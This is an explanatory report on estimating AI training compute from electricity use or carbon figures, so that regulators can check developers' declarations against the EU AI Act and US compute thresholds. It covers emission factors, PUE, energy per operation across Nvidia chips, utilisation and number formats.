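# Electricity use and grid carbon intensity as a proxy for AI training compute

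## What does it mean to infer training compute from electricity or carbon?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Several laws use it to decide which developers have extra duties; the EU's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. Regulators cannot measure training compute directly, so they can either accept the developer's figure or estimate it from something else. Electricity is an obvious candidate because every operation on a chip uses some, but developers do not always publish their electricity use. If the only public figure is the tonnes of carbon dioxide that a developer attributes to a training run, regulators have to estimate electricity use from carbon before they can estimate compute.

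### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Floating-point numbers are the computer's form of scientific notation, a row of digits with an exponent, and the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a FLOP as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training consists mostly of multiplying such numbers and adding up the results. Chip makers usually count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and so does *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Some counting software treats the multiplication and addition as one operation, so two correct counts of the same run can differ by a factor of two.

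FLOP is a total number of operations, but it is easy to confuse with a speed, the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that does most AI training. The chip's top speed is 312 trillion operations per second, and a week at that speed gives a total compute of about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

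Chips in a real training run fall well short of their top speed. They wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a run achieves in useful operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put it between 20% and 60% for language models. A developer who knows its utilisation can calculate training compute directly:

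training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

The European Commission (2025) works through an example in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. A language model took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A second method, which needs no hardware data, multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), then by six. For most language models, this gives roughly the same answer. Both methods need information that the developer holds, so an outsider might turn to electricity instead.

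Lawmakers count training operations because, as Heim and Koessler explain, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can calculate the number before release. The link between compute and capability is loose. Lawmakers describe compute in *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the link has weakened since they drafted the Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

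### The chain from carbon to operations

Electricity meters count kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kilowatt-hour is what a device drawing 1,000 watts uses in an hour. A watt is one joule per second, so a kilowatt-hour equals 1,000 × 3,600, or 3.6 million, joules. With that, the whole inference fits on one line:

operations = (carbon figure in kg ÷ emission factor in kg/kWh) × 3.6 million J/kWh ÷ PUE ÷ energy per operation in J

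The carbon figure is the mass of greenhouse gas that a developer or researcher reports for the training. It is given in CO2-equivalent (CO2e), which counts other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The emission factor, also called grid carbon intensity, is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It is high where power stations burn coal and low where they are hydroelectric or nuclear. Dividing the carbon figure by the emission factor gives the electricity used in kilowatt-hours.

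Part of that electricity runs cooling and other building equipment instead of computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data centre's total electricity to the electricity its computers use, so a PUE of 1.2 means the building draws 1.2 kWh for every 1 kWh its computers use. *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (Jagannadharao, Beckage and colleagues, 2024) recommends PUE as a first step but calls it imperfect. Cooling depends on the weather, lags behind the computing load and does not rise in proportion to it, so a site's typical PUE may not fit a particular job.

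The last term, energy per operation, is the electricity that the computing equipment spends for each operation that counts towards training compute. A calculation with round, invented inputs shows the units at work:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon figure | 4,000 tonnes CO2e | 4 million kg |
| Electricity for the data centre | ÷ 0.4 kg/kWh | 10 million kWh |
| The same in joules | × 3.6 million J/kWh | 3.6 × 10^13 J |
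| Electricity for the computers | ÷ PUE of 1.2 | 3 × 10^13 J |
| Operations | ÷ 3 × 10^-12 J per operation | 10^25 FLOP |

Utilisation does not appear in the formula, but it affects the energy used per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives a machine's power as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the electricity each operation uses (the "exchange rate"), and P₀ is the power draw unrelated to calculation. Dividing by F gives the total energy per operation, r + P₀/F. When chips sit waiting, F falls and the overhead is spread over fewer operations, so each one uses more energy. The effect can be large. Jagannadharao and colleagues report that, in experiments at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, stalled processors accounted for far more energy than the computing itself.

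According to Kimpson and colleagues, r also varies on a single chip, depending on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where the data sit in memory, and the voltage. The European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may use less electricity for the same legal total.

Energy per operation is defined for an operation "that counts" because not every operation the chips execute counts toward the legal figure. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and have the chips calculate them again later, and the European Commission lets providers leave this recomputation out of the figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Recomputation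 still uses electricity, so a regulator who divided that run's electricity use by the energy per *executed* operation would overshoot the legal figure by half.

### Two proxies, and the direction of the calculation

Electricity and carbon are different proxies for training compute. Estimating compute from measured electricity takes one conversion, from joules to operations, plus a PUE correction if the meter covers the whole building rather than just the computers' own supply. Estimating it from a carbon figure takes an additional conversion, from kilograms back into kilowatt-hours.

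A carbon figure for a training run is an electricity figure multiplied by an emission factor, not a direct measurement. It therefore adds no information about compute beyond the electricity figure, and readers who don't know the emission factor can't recover the electricity figure from it.

Researchers normally estimate a model's energy use or emissions from the computing it required. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual practice, which is to multiply the hardware's power by the run's GPU-hours, or the measured energy per operation by the number of operations. Many estimates use the manufacturer's rated maximum power instead of measured power. Multiplying the resulting energy by PUE and an emission factor gives the carbon emissions.

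A regulator would have to work backwards from electricity or carbon to compute, which is harder than the algebra suggests. Kimpson and colleagues point out that many different workloads can produce the same record of power use. In the example above, 3 × 10^13 joules correspond to 10^25 operations at 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, but also to 2 × 10^25 operations at 1.5 picojoules each. The regulator would therefore have to find out or guess which hardware and number format the developer used, which someone calculating energy from compute already knows.

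A published energy estimate may not be independent evidence of training compute. If a developer calculated its energy use by multiplying GPU-hours by rated power, dividing the estimate by rated power only recovers the original GPU-hours. The result will match the developer's hardware records even if those records are wrong.

### How errors build up

The estimate is calculated by multiplying and dividing, so relative errors in its inputs multiply. Suppose the emission factor may be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the PUE by 1.1 and the energy per operation by 2. If all three errors shift the result in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 1.5 × 1.1 × 2 = 3.3. The true value for the table's 10^25 could then be anywhere between 3 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25.

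Independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, factors add instead of multiplying, and independent errors of typical size combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.1)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 0.81, a factor of about 2.2

Starting from measured electricity removes the need for an emission factor, but this lowers the figure only to 2.0. Starting from carbon therefore adds little uncertainty if the errors are random, because the largest error dominates. If the errors are in the same direction, as one should expect when a developer with an interest in the outcome picks the inputs, starting from carbon multiplies the uncertainty by the full factor of 1.5.

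The European Commission allows providers a 30% margin of error on their own estimates of training compute. If the chain of inference contained three equal errors in the same direction, each would have to stay below about 9% for the result to fall within that margin.

### What a proxy must offer to be verifiable

A proxy can help a regulator verify a declaration if the proxy comes from an independent source, its error is known, and the reporter cannot easily skew it through convenient choices.

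An energy figure is independent evidence only if it comes from someone other than the developer, which rules out a kilowatt-hour total from the developer's own report. A grid company's meter readings qualify, at least in principle, and so might the records of a cloud company that rents out the chips. Heim and Koessler list such outside verification as an advantage of using compute as a regulatory measure. Erben and colleagues discuss a concordance check, which compares several estimates of the same run's compute, including one inferred from its energy consumption. They concede that the check cannot detect fraud when the provider supplies all the inputs. It can still catch mistakes, and a dishonest developer would have to keep more numbers consistent to pass it.

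The size of the error has to be known in advance, and it matters more the closer a run is to the threshold. An estimate that could be off by a factor of two is good enough if it comes to a tenth of the legal limit, but at 80% of the limit it can't show whether the run exceeded it. The point of measurement also matters. Jagannadharao and colleagues explain that a meter at the wall captures every loss but may include other people's jobs, while readings from inside the machine are easier to tie to one job but are often estimates themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a small fraction of all AI computing could go undetected because it falls within the margin of error of physical sensors.

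Erben and colleagues note that the two standard ways of calculating training compute can differ by a factor of two, and they would treat a more than tenfold gap between declared and estimated compute as evidence of non-compliance. That allowance is generous, because a developer could declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 3 × 10^25 and stay below the EU threshold while understating its compute by a factor of only 3.3.

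Carbon's greatest weakness as a proxy is that a developer can lower the reported figure by choosing a convenient emission factor. A developer that used the 10 million kWh in the table might calculate its emissions at 0.1 kg/kWh, perhaps because it has a contract for low-carbon power, and report 1,000 tonnes. A regulator who divides that by the local grid's 0.4 kg/kWh would arrive at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the true number, even though the developer has not lied. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute itself is harder to manipulate, because a developer who cuts it generally ends up with a weaker model. A developer can change the emission factor without affecting the model.

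Requiring the developer to disclose the emission factor it used can fix this weakness, because the regulator can then divide the reported emissions by the same factor to recover electricity use, even if that factor understates emissions. The same goes for PUE. Disclosure does not work for energy per operation, which reports seldom include and which the developer can change between runs through the number format and the chips' voltage.

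## What do the laws require developers to report, and who proposed checking it against energy?

The European Union, California and New York all attach legal duties to training compute, but only the EU also requires developers to document how much energy a model used. Erben and colleagues proposed checking the compute figure against the energy figure in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre.

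### The thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the stricter rules for these models, the company that puts one on the market (its "provider") must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can, on other grounds, apply the stricter rules to a model trained with less compute.

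The EU uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify this threshold with eight models that have 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's main threshold. SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer that trained partly with integer operations would get different totals for California and the EU.

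A federal threshold may follow. A draft bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated among US lawmakers in autumn 2026, and that Politico published on 16 October, classifies models as "frontier" above 10^25 FLOP. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the FLOP threshold on 17 October, in a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks accepts that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expects that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

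The objection makes most sense if it is about fixed compute thresholds. Each generation of chips performs more operations per dollar, so each year more companies can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A revenue test would spare the smaller ones. California's SB 53 has such a test and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Safety advocates attacked the draft for the opposite reason. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since said it will revise the bill. The compute threshold may well stay where it is, since the advocates' main complaint was about stopping dangerous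 models.

The table converts the thresholds into hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation.

| Threshold | Where it appears | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, general-purpose models | 56,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, models with systemic risk; Anthropic's draft bill | 5.6 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York | 56 million |

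A lower threshold is harder to check with electricity data because a smaller run is harder to detect within a large company's total consumption. In the earlier worked example, a run of 10^25 FLOP took 10 million kWh, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100 million kWh.

### What EU providers notify and document

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it, and to supply the information that demonstrates this. Developers normally know before training starts that a model will meet the threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has an approximate parameter count and knows the maximum compute available three to twelve months before training. Days to two weeks before training, it has a final configuration and has committed the hardware. They recommend notification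 at this later point, before the developer uses most of the compute.

The notified number would then be a forecast. A regulator would have no electricity figure to compare it with until the run was under way, and no complete figure until the run ended, typically two to six months later. The notification could still help with an energy check, because Erben and colleagues want it to include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the number format and the planned duration. A regulator needs most of these to convert electricity into operations.

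Article 53 separately requires providers to document their general-purpose models, including those below 10^25 FLOP. Annex XI requires this documentation to include "the computational resources used to train the model", the training time, and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Providers must keep the documentation current and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models) or a national authority on request, but they do not have to publish it.

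The Annex XI file matters more for an energy check than the notification does, because a developer that wanted to avoid the stricter class would declare a number below 10^25 FLOP and send no notification. The file would then be the regulator's main source of figures. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from the documentation duty, under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. A provider that released an open model and put its compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have no energy figure on file. The Commission could still ask for one under its general power to request information.

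"Energy consumption of the model" is also ambiguous, since a model uses electricity both in training and whenever someone runs it. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) interprets the duty as covering both. A combined total would be useless for estimating training compute, because a popular model can keep using electricity for years after training ends. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures providers can follow to show compliance, avoids this problem because its form has a separate entry for training energy.

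### When the energy figure comes from compute

Annex XI lets providers that do not know their energy use base the figure on the computational resources used, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. The rule is sensible for estimating roughly how much electricity AI consumes, but it does not help check declared compute, because a regulator would only be converting the developer's own number into kilowatt-hours and back.

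Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 8 × 10^24. At 3 picojoules per operation and a PUE of 1.2, the run uses 30 million kWh. Rather than report that figure, the developer calculates energy use from the declared compute and reports 8 million kWh. A regulator who converts this back to compute with the same inputs gets 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the declaration.

In symbols, let D be the declared compute and e the energy per operation:

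reported energy = D × e × PUE

inferred compute = reported energy ÷ (e × PUE) = D

Neither line includes the true compute. If the regulator assumes 2 picojoules per operation instead of 3, the inferred compute rises to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the disagreement comes entirely from the regulator's assumption. An honest developer with the same declaration would also fail the check.

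A regulator therefore needs to know how the provider arrived at its kilowatt-hours. It could check the declared compute against a reading from the data centre's meters, but not against an energy figure calculated from that same FLOP count. The Code's form asks providers to describe their estimation method, so the regulator should at least be able to tell which kind of figure it has.

### The Commission's rules for calculating compute

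The European Commission's guidelines, dated 18 July 2025, are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission says it will review them in light of practical experience and changes in technology, and the Act also provides for updates to the 10^25 threshold.

Providers may use any method to estimate training compute if they judge the result to be within a 30% margin of error, and they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The European Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for instance before training is complete. The 30% applies to the reported number, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP is estimating that the true value lies between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. A provider could therefore report as little as 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP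 in good faith for a model that had reached the threshold.

The guidelines write the hardware formula for training compute (C) with N for the number of chips, L for the seconds of use, H for peak speed and U for utilisation:

C = N · L · H · U

A developer that uses several types of chip takes a weighted average for H. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that is about 10^23 FLOP.

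The 50% utilisation is an assumption, and the compute estimate is proportional to it. The Commission's estimate of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the language model trained on H100s would fall to 2.6 × 10^23 at 20% utilisation and rise to 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%, the two ends of Erben and colleagues' range. So even an outsider who knows the exact chip-hours can be unsure of the compute by a factor of three.

Operations count equally at any precision, so totals are easy to add up, but H still depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If a regulator assumed the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run, with the same chip-hours and utilisation, they would calculate only about half the operations that count under the law.

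### The proposal to compare compute with energy

Neither of the two standard methods in the Commission's guidelines uses electricity consumption to estimate training compute. Erben and colleagues proposed adding an estimate based on it. Their study is part of a collection by outside experts and does not represent the Commission's position. The Commission took advice from the same pool of experts when it wrote the guidelines, but did not include the energy comparison.

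Erben and colleagues distinguish between a provider that understates the compute of a model it has declared and one that does not declare the model at all. Comparing estimates only helps with understatement, because a regulator needs a declaration to compare against.

The comparison begins with two estimates of training compute from the provider, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's parameters and training data. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap between the two as evidence of non-compliance. They would also count a conflict with other information from the provider. The regulator can ask for the inputs behind each estimate. It can also make its own estimate by inferring from the energy used in training how many hours the hardware ran, then converting those hours into FLOP.

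The study does not write out this last calculation, but it follows from the hardware formula:

chip-hours = electricity in kWh ÷ PUE ÷ power per chip in kW

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × H × U

Take a provider that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP and reports 12 million kWh for training on H100s. With a PUE of 1.2, the computers used 10 million kWh. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1 kW, a round number for illustration, the run took 10 million chip-hours. The compute then depends on utilisation:

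| Assumed utilisation | Inferred training compute |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The results fall on both sides of the EU threshold. The provider's declaration implies a utilisation of 25%, which is low but plausible. To reject the declaration, the regulator would have to show that the chips' utilisation was higher, and the developer holds the utilisation records.

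Erben and colleagues set no separate tolerance for the estimate from energy, so how large a gap should count as suspicious is also unsettled. The next table shows what three possible tolerances would mean for a provider that declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Tolerance | True values it would allow |
|---|---|
| 30%, the Commission's margin for providers | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Factor of 2, the spread between standard methods | 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
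| Factor of 10, evidence of non-compliance | 8 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP |

If the check allowed a tenfold gap, a developer could pass with a run eight times the legal threshold. A twofold limit would catch far more such runs, but it would also flag honest developers whenever the energy conversion was off by that much. The regulator could use both limits, treating a twofold gap as a reason to ask questions and a tenfold gap as evidence of an offence. Erben and colleagues already suggest requesting more detailed justifications, so this would require little change to their scheme.

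Good energy data may be harder to get than Erben and colleagues imply. They suggest two possible sources, the energy entry in Annex XI and companies' wider environmental reporting, and say the data must be sufficiently granular. The Annex XI entry may itself be calculated from compute, which would make the check circular. Corporate environmental reports usually cover an entire company for a full year and often give emissions in tonnes of carbon. A regulator using such a report would have to separate a single training run from everything else the company did, then choose an emission factor to convert emissions into energy.

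The study also assumes that the regulator will require both standard estimates from every provider. The guidelines let a provider choose one, but the Commission could request the other.

Erben and colleagues consider the whole approach highly feasible because the Act already gives the regulator access to the inputs. But they have a serious reservation about fraud. To verify a declaration without relying on the provider's word, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. They also consider records from cloud companies as an alternative.

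### Progress towards a method for measuring energy

Article 53 of the EU AI Act empowers the Commission to set methods for measuring and calculating the compute and energy entries in Annex XI, so that providers' documentation is comparable and verifiable. Preparatory work began in 2024, when the Commission invited bids for a study on energy-efficient, low-emission AI, according to White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*.

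The Code of Practice came out in July 2025, before any such method existed. It lets a provider omit its training-energy figure if it cannot estimate the figure because a compute or hardware supplier has withheld critical information. That month, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called the exemption a major loophole. Lagodinsky asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate.

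Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint alleges that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act and makes the transparency duties unenforceable, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in October in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*. The wording of Annex XI supports the first allegation. If providers may base an unknown energy figure on compute, which they have to document anyway, nearly all of them should be able to produce some estimate. The exemption makes little difference to checking compute, because most of the missing estimates would have been calculated from compute in the first place. It matters more that a developer who rents its chips has less reason to press the cloud company for measured data.

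The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting and to explain why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give the Code general validity across the EU.

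Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome. The Commission can ignore this encouragement because the Ombudsman's decisions do not bind EU institutions.

While the inquiry was open, the Commission consulted AI developers and others on how to measure energy use. The consultation ran until 15 May 2026 and will inform the study and a measurement framework for the Act's energy objectives, and perhaps an energy and emissions label for AI. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission says a comprehensive picture requires data on computational resources, electricity consumption and hardware. A regulator would need the same data to make the comparison Erben and colleagues propose. Enlit reported in April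 that the consultation also covered whether these data are available and accessible for both training and use, so the Commission was still finding out what providers could supply.

The framework may be unsuitable for verification even if it achieves its own aims. Energy estimates derived from compute are adequate for a label that compares the efficiency of models, provided everyone derives them in the same way. Checking declared compute, however, requires measured electricity use. A standard formula for estimating energy from FLOP would make the two figures agree more reliably, but their agreement would be no better evidence that the declared compute was correct, because one figure would be calculated from the other.

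The Commission can ask for measurements before the framework is ready. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by requesting information, evaluating models, requiring changes or a recall, and imposing fines. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a provider for answering a request with incorrect or misleading information. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could demand metered kilowatt-hours for a particular training run, but until it settles on a method, two providers could answer the same request with figures that cover different equipment or different stages of training.

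## How many operations does a kilowatt-hour represent?

An Nvidia H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed performs about 2 × 10^18 operations per kilowatt-hour. The older A100 performs a little over half as many, and Nvidia's newest chip, using 8-bit numbers, performs more than five times as many as the H100.

### Power divided by speed

Dividing a chip's power by the number of operations it completes each second gives the joules spent on each:

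energy per operation = power ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 W and a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation it completes about 396 trillion per second, so each operation takes 700 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14) joules, or about 1.8 picojoules. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then uses 1.8 × 10^13 J, which is 4.9 million kWh, or 4.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh). *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) gives 400 W and 312 trillion operations per second for the A100. At the same utilisation, that chip would use 3.2 picojoules per operation and 8.9 GWh for the same run. These totals cover only the chips, not the rest of the server or the building.

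The peak speed is easy to overstate. Nvidia's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen, which publishes the chip's specifications for users of its computing cluster, explains that the starred speeds are "with sparsity" and that the values without it are half as high. Sparsity skips multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern, and ordinary training does not use it. A regulator who applied 40% utilisation to the starred number would infer twice as many operations as the chips performed.

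The next table repeats the calculation for newer chips. Nvidia publishes power and speed for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, the two generations after the H100. For Rubin, its current chip, Nvidia gives speeds but no power rating, so the table uses the 2,300 W reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. All rows assume rated power and 40% utilisation.

| Chip | Number format | Rated power | Peak speed (trillion operations/s) | Energy per operation | Electricity for 10^25 FLOP |
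|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | 400 W | 312 | 3.2 pJ | 8.9 GWh |
| H100 | 16-bit | 700 W | 989 | 1.8 pJ | 4.9 GWh |
| H100 | 8-bit | 700 W | 1,979 | 0.88 pJ | 2.5 GWh |
| Blackwell | 8-bit | 1,200 W | 5,000 | 0.60 pJ | 1.7 GWh |
| Blackwell Ultra | 8-bit | 1,400 W | 5,000 | 0.70 pJ | 1.9 GWh |
| Blackwell Ultra | 4-bit | 1,400 W | 15,000 | 0.23 pJ | 0.65 GWh |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 2,300 W | 4,000 | 1.4 pJ | 4.0 GWh |
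| Rubin | 8-bit | 2,300 W | 17,500 | 0.33 pJ | 0.91 GWh |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 2,300 W | 35,000 | 0.16 pJ | 0.46 GWh |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 20. How much efficiency a newer chip gains, if any, depends on the number format. Rubin uses only 19% less energy per operation than the H100 with 16-bit numbers, but 63% less with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell Ultra is slightly less efficient than Blackwell at 8-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia raised its rated power and improved only its 4-bit speed. The age of a data centre's chips is therefore little help to a regulator who doesn't also know the number format.

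### What 8-bit arithmetic does to the legal count

The legal count ignores precision, so the same electricity can correspond to very different totals. At 40% utilisation, 4.9 GWh on H100s corresponds to 10^25 FLOP if the developer used 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^25 if it used 8-bit ones. On Rubin chips, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers multiplies the total by 4.4 instead of 2. A developer could use about 3.7 GWh on Rubin chips to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, which is four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A regulator who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would convert that electricity use into 9 × 10^24 FLOP and conclude that the model was below the threshold.

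Actual savings are smaller than the peak speeds suggest. For Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*, engineers trained models with 8 billion parameters on Blackwell chips in several formats and measured the speed:

| Format | Speed per chip (trillion operations/s) | Compared with 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,165 | – |
| 8-bit | 1,547 | 1.33 times |
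| 4-bit | 1,850 | 1.59 times |

In this test, 4-bit training on a Blackwell chip was 20% faster than 8-bit training, although 4-bit arithmetic is in theory twice as fast. One reason is that the engineers kept the last four layers in 16-bit numbers, because models trained entirely in 4-bit failed to converge. If the chips drew the same power in every format, 8-bit training would use 25% less energy per operation than 16-bit training, and 4-bit training would use 37% less. Models of this size are small by current standards, and larger ones may gain more.

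The measured speeds should reassure a regulator about the size of the error, but not about how often it will arise. After training on a trillion tokens, the models trained in shorter formats did about as well on standard tests as the 16-bit ones. Developers can therefore train faster with almost no loss of quality, so a regulator cannot assume 16-bit arithmetic by default. A run may also mix formats, in which case the regulator needs to know which parts of the model used which format.

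### How much utilisation varies between models

The 40% in these calculations is a convenient middle value. Utilisation depends heavily on what the developer is training. Nvidia's *Performance* lists speeds achieved with the company's own training software. On H100s with 8-bit numbers, Llama 3.1 405B trains at 822 trillion operations per second per chip (42% of peak) and Qwen3 30B at 203 trillion (10%). Qwen3 30B is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and such models tend to leave chips waiting for data more often.

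If the chips drew their full 700 W, Llama would take 0.85 picojoules per operation and Qwen would take 3.4 picojoules. A kilowatt-hour would then represent four times as many operations for Llama as for Qwen, although both use the same chip and number format. The real gap is probably narrower, because a chip that spends more time waiting draws somewhat less power. Qwen's 10% utilization is still far below the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider normal for language models, so a regulator who relied on their range would overestimate Qwen's compute.

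In a later release of the list, Nvidia gives a similar spread for Blackwell Ultra chips, from 748 to 1,635 trillion operations per second for 8-bit training, depending on the model. Utilisation also depends on the number format. Nvidia reports that Llama 3.1 405B reaches 53% of peak on these chips with 8-bit numbers but only 24% with 4-bit ones. Assuming 40% for both would underestimate the operations in the 8-bit run and overestimate them in the 4-bit run.

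Software also improves, so any table of energy per operation goes out of date. With release 26.04 of its software, Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Blackwell Ultra chips at 1,290 trillion operations per second per chip. With release 26.06, the speed rose to 1,648 trillion on the same chips and in the same format. A regulator who used the older figure for a run on the newer software would miss 22% of the operations. The older Blackwell systems improved more, from an early result of 606 trillion that Nvidia cites for the same model to 1,292 trillion in release 26.06.

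Developers can also change the energy per operation by limiting the chips' power. Makin and Maliakkal describe an experiment at a supercomputing centre in which capping GPUs at 90% of peak power cut energy use by 12–15% and lengthened training by 3%. The chips did the same work, so the energy per operation also fell by 12–15%. Capping power is a legitimate way to save money, and no one could detect it from the electricity total.

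### How far rated power overstates real draw

A chip's rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), is the maximum its cooling has to handle. In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton calls it a common error to treat TDP as the actual power draw, and suggests 75% of TDP as a rule of thumb, with a wide range around that figure.

The rule comes from early results of a study now available in full, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025). The study uses power readings from servers with eight H100s each. Some came from a single server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, and the rest from a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, that had published its readings as part of an industry benchmark. The data contain 116,646 readings from nine training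 jobs, which ran on between one and 64 servers. The researchers weighted the jobs equally because the cloud company had recorded power every two seconds and the laboratory only every five minutes.

Each server has a rated power of 10.2 kW. The readings were well below it:

| State of the server | Power | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.8 kW | 18% |
| Image model, small batches (average) | 4.6 kW | 45% |
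| GPT-3 175B on 64 servers (average per server) | 7.7 kW | 75% |
| Llama 13B on one server (average) | 7.8 kW | 76% |
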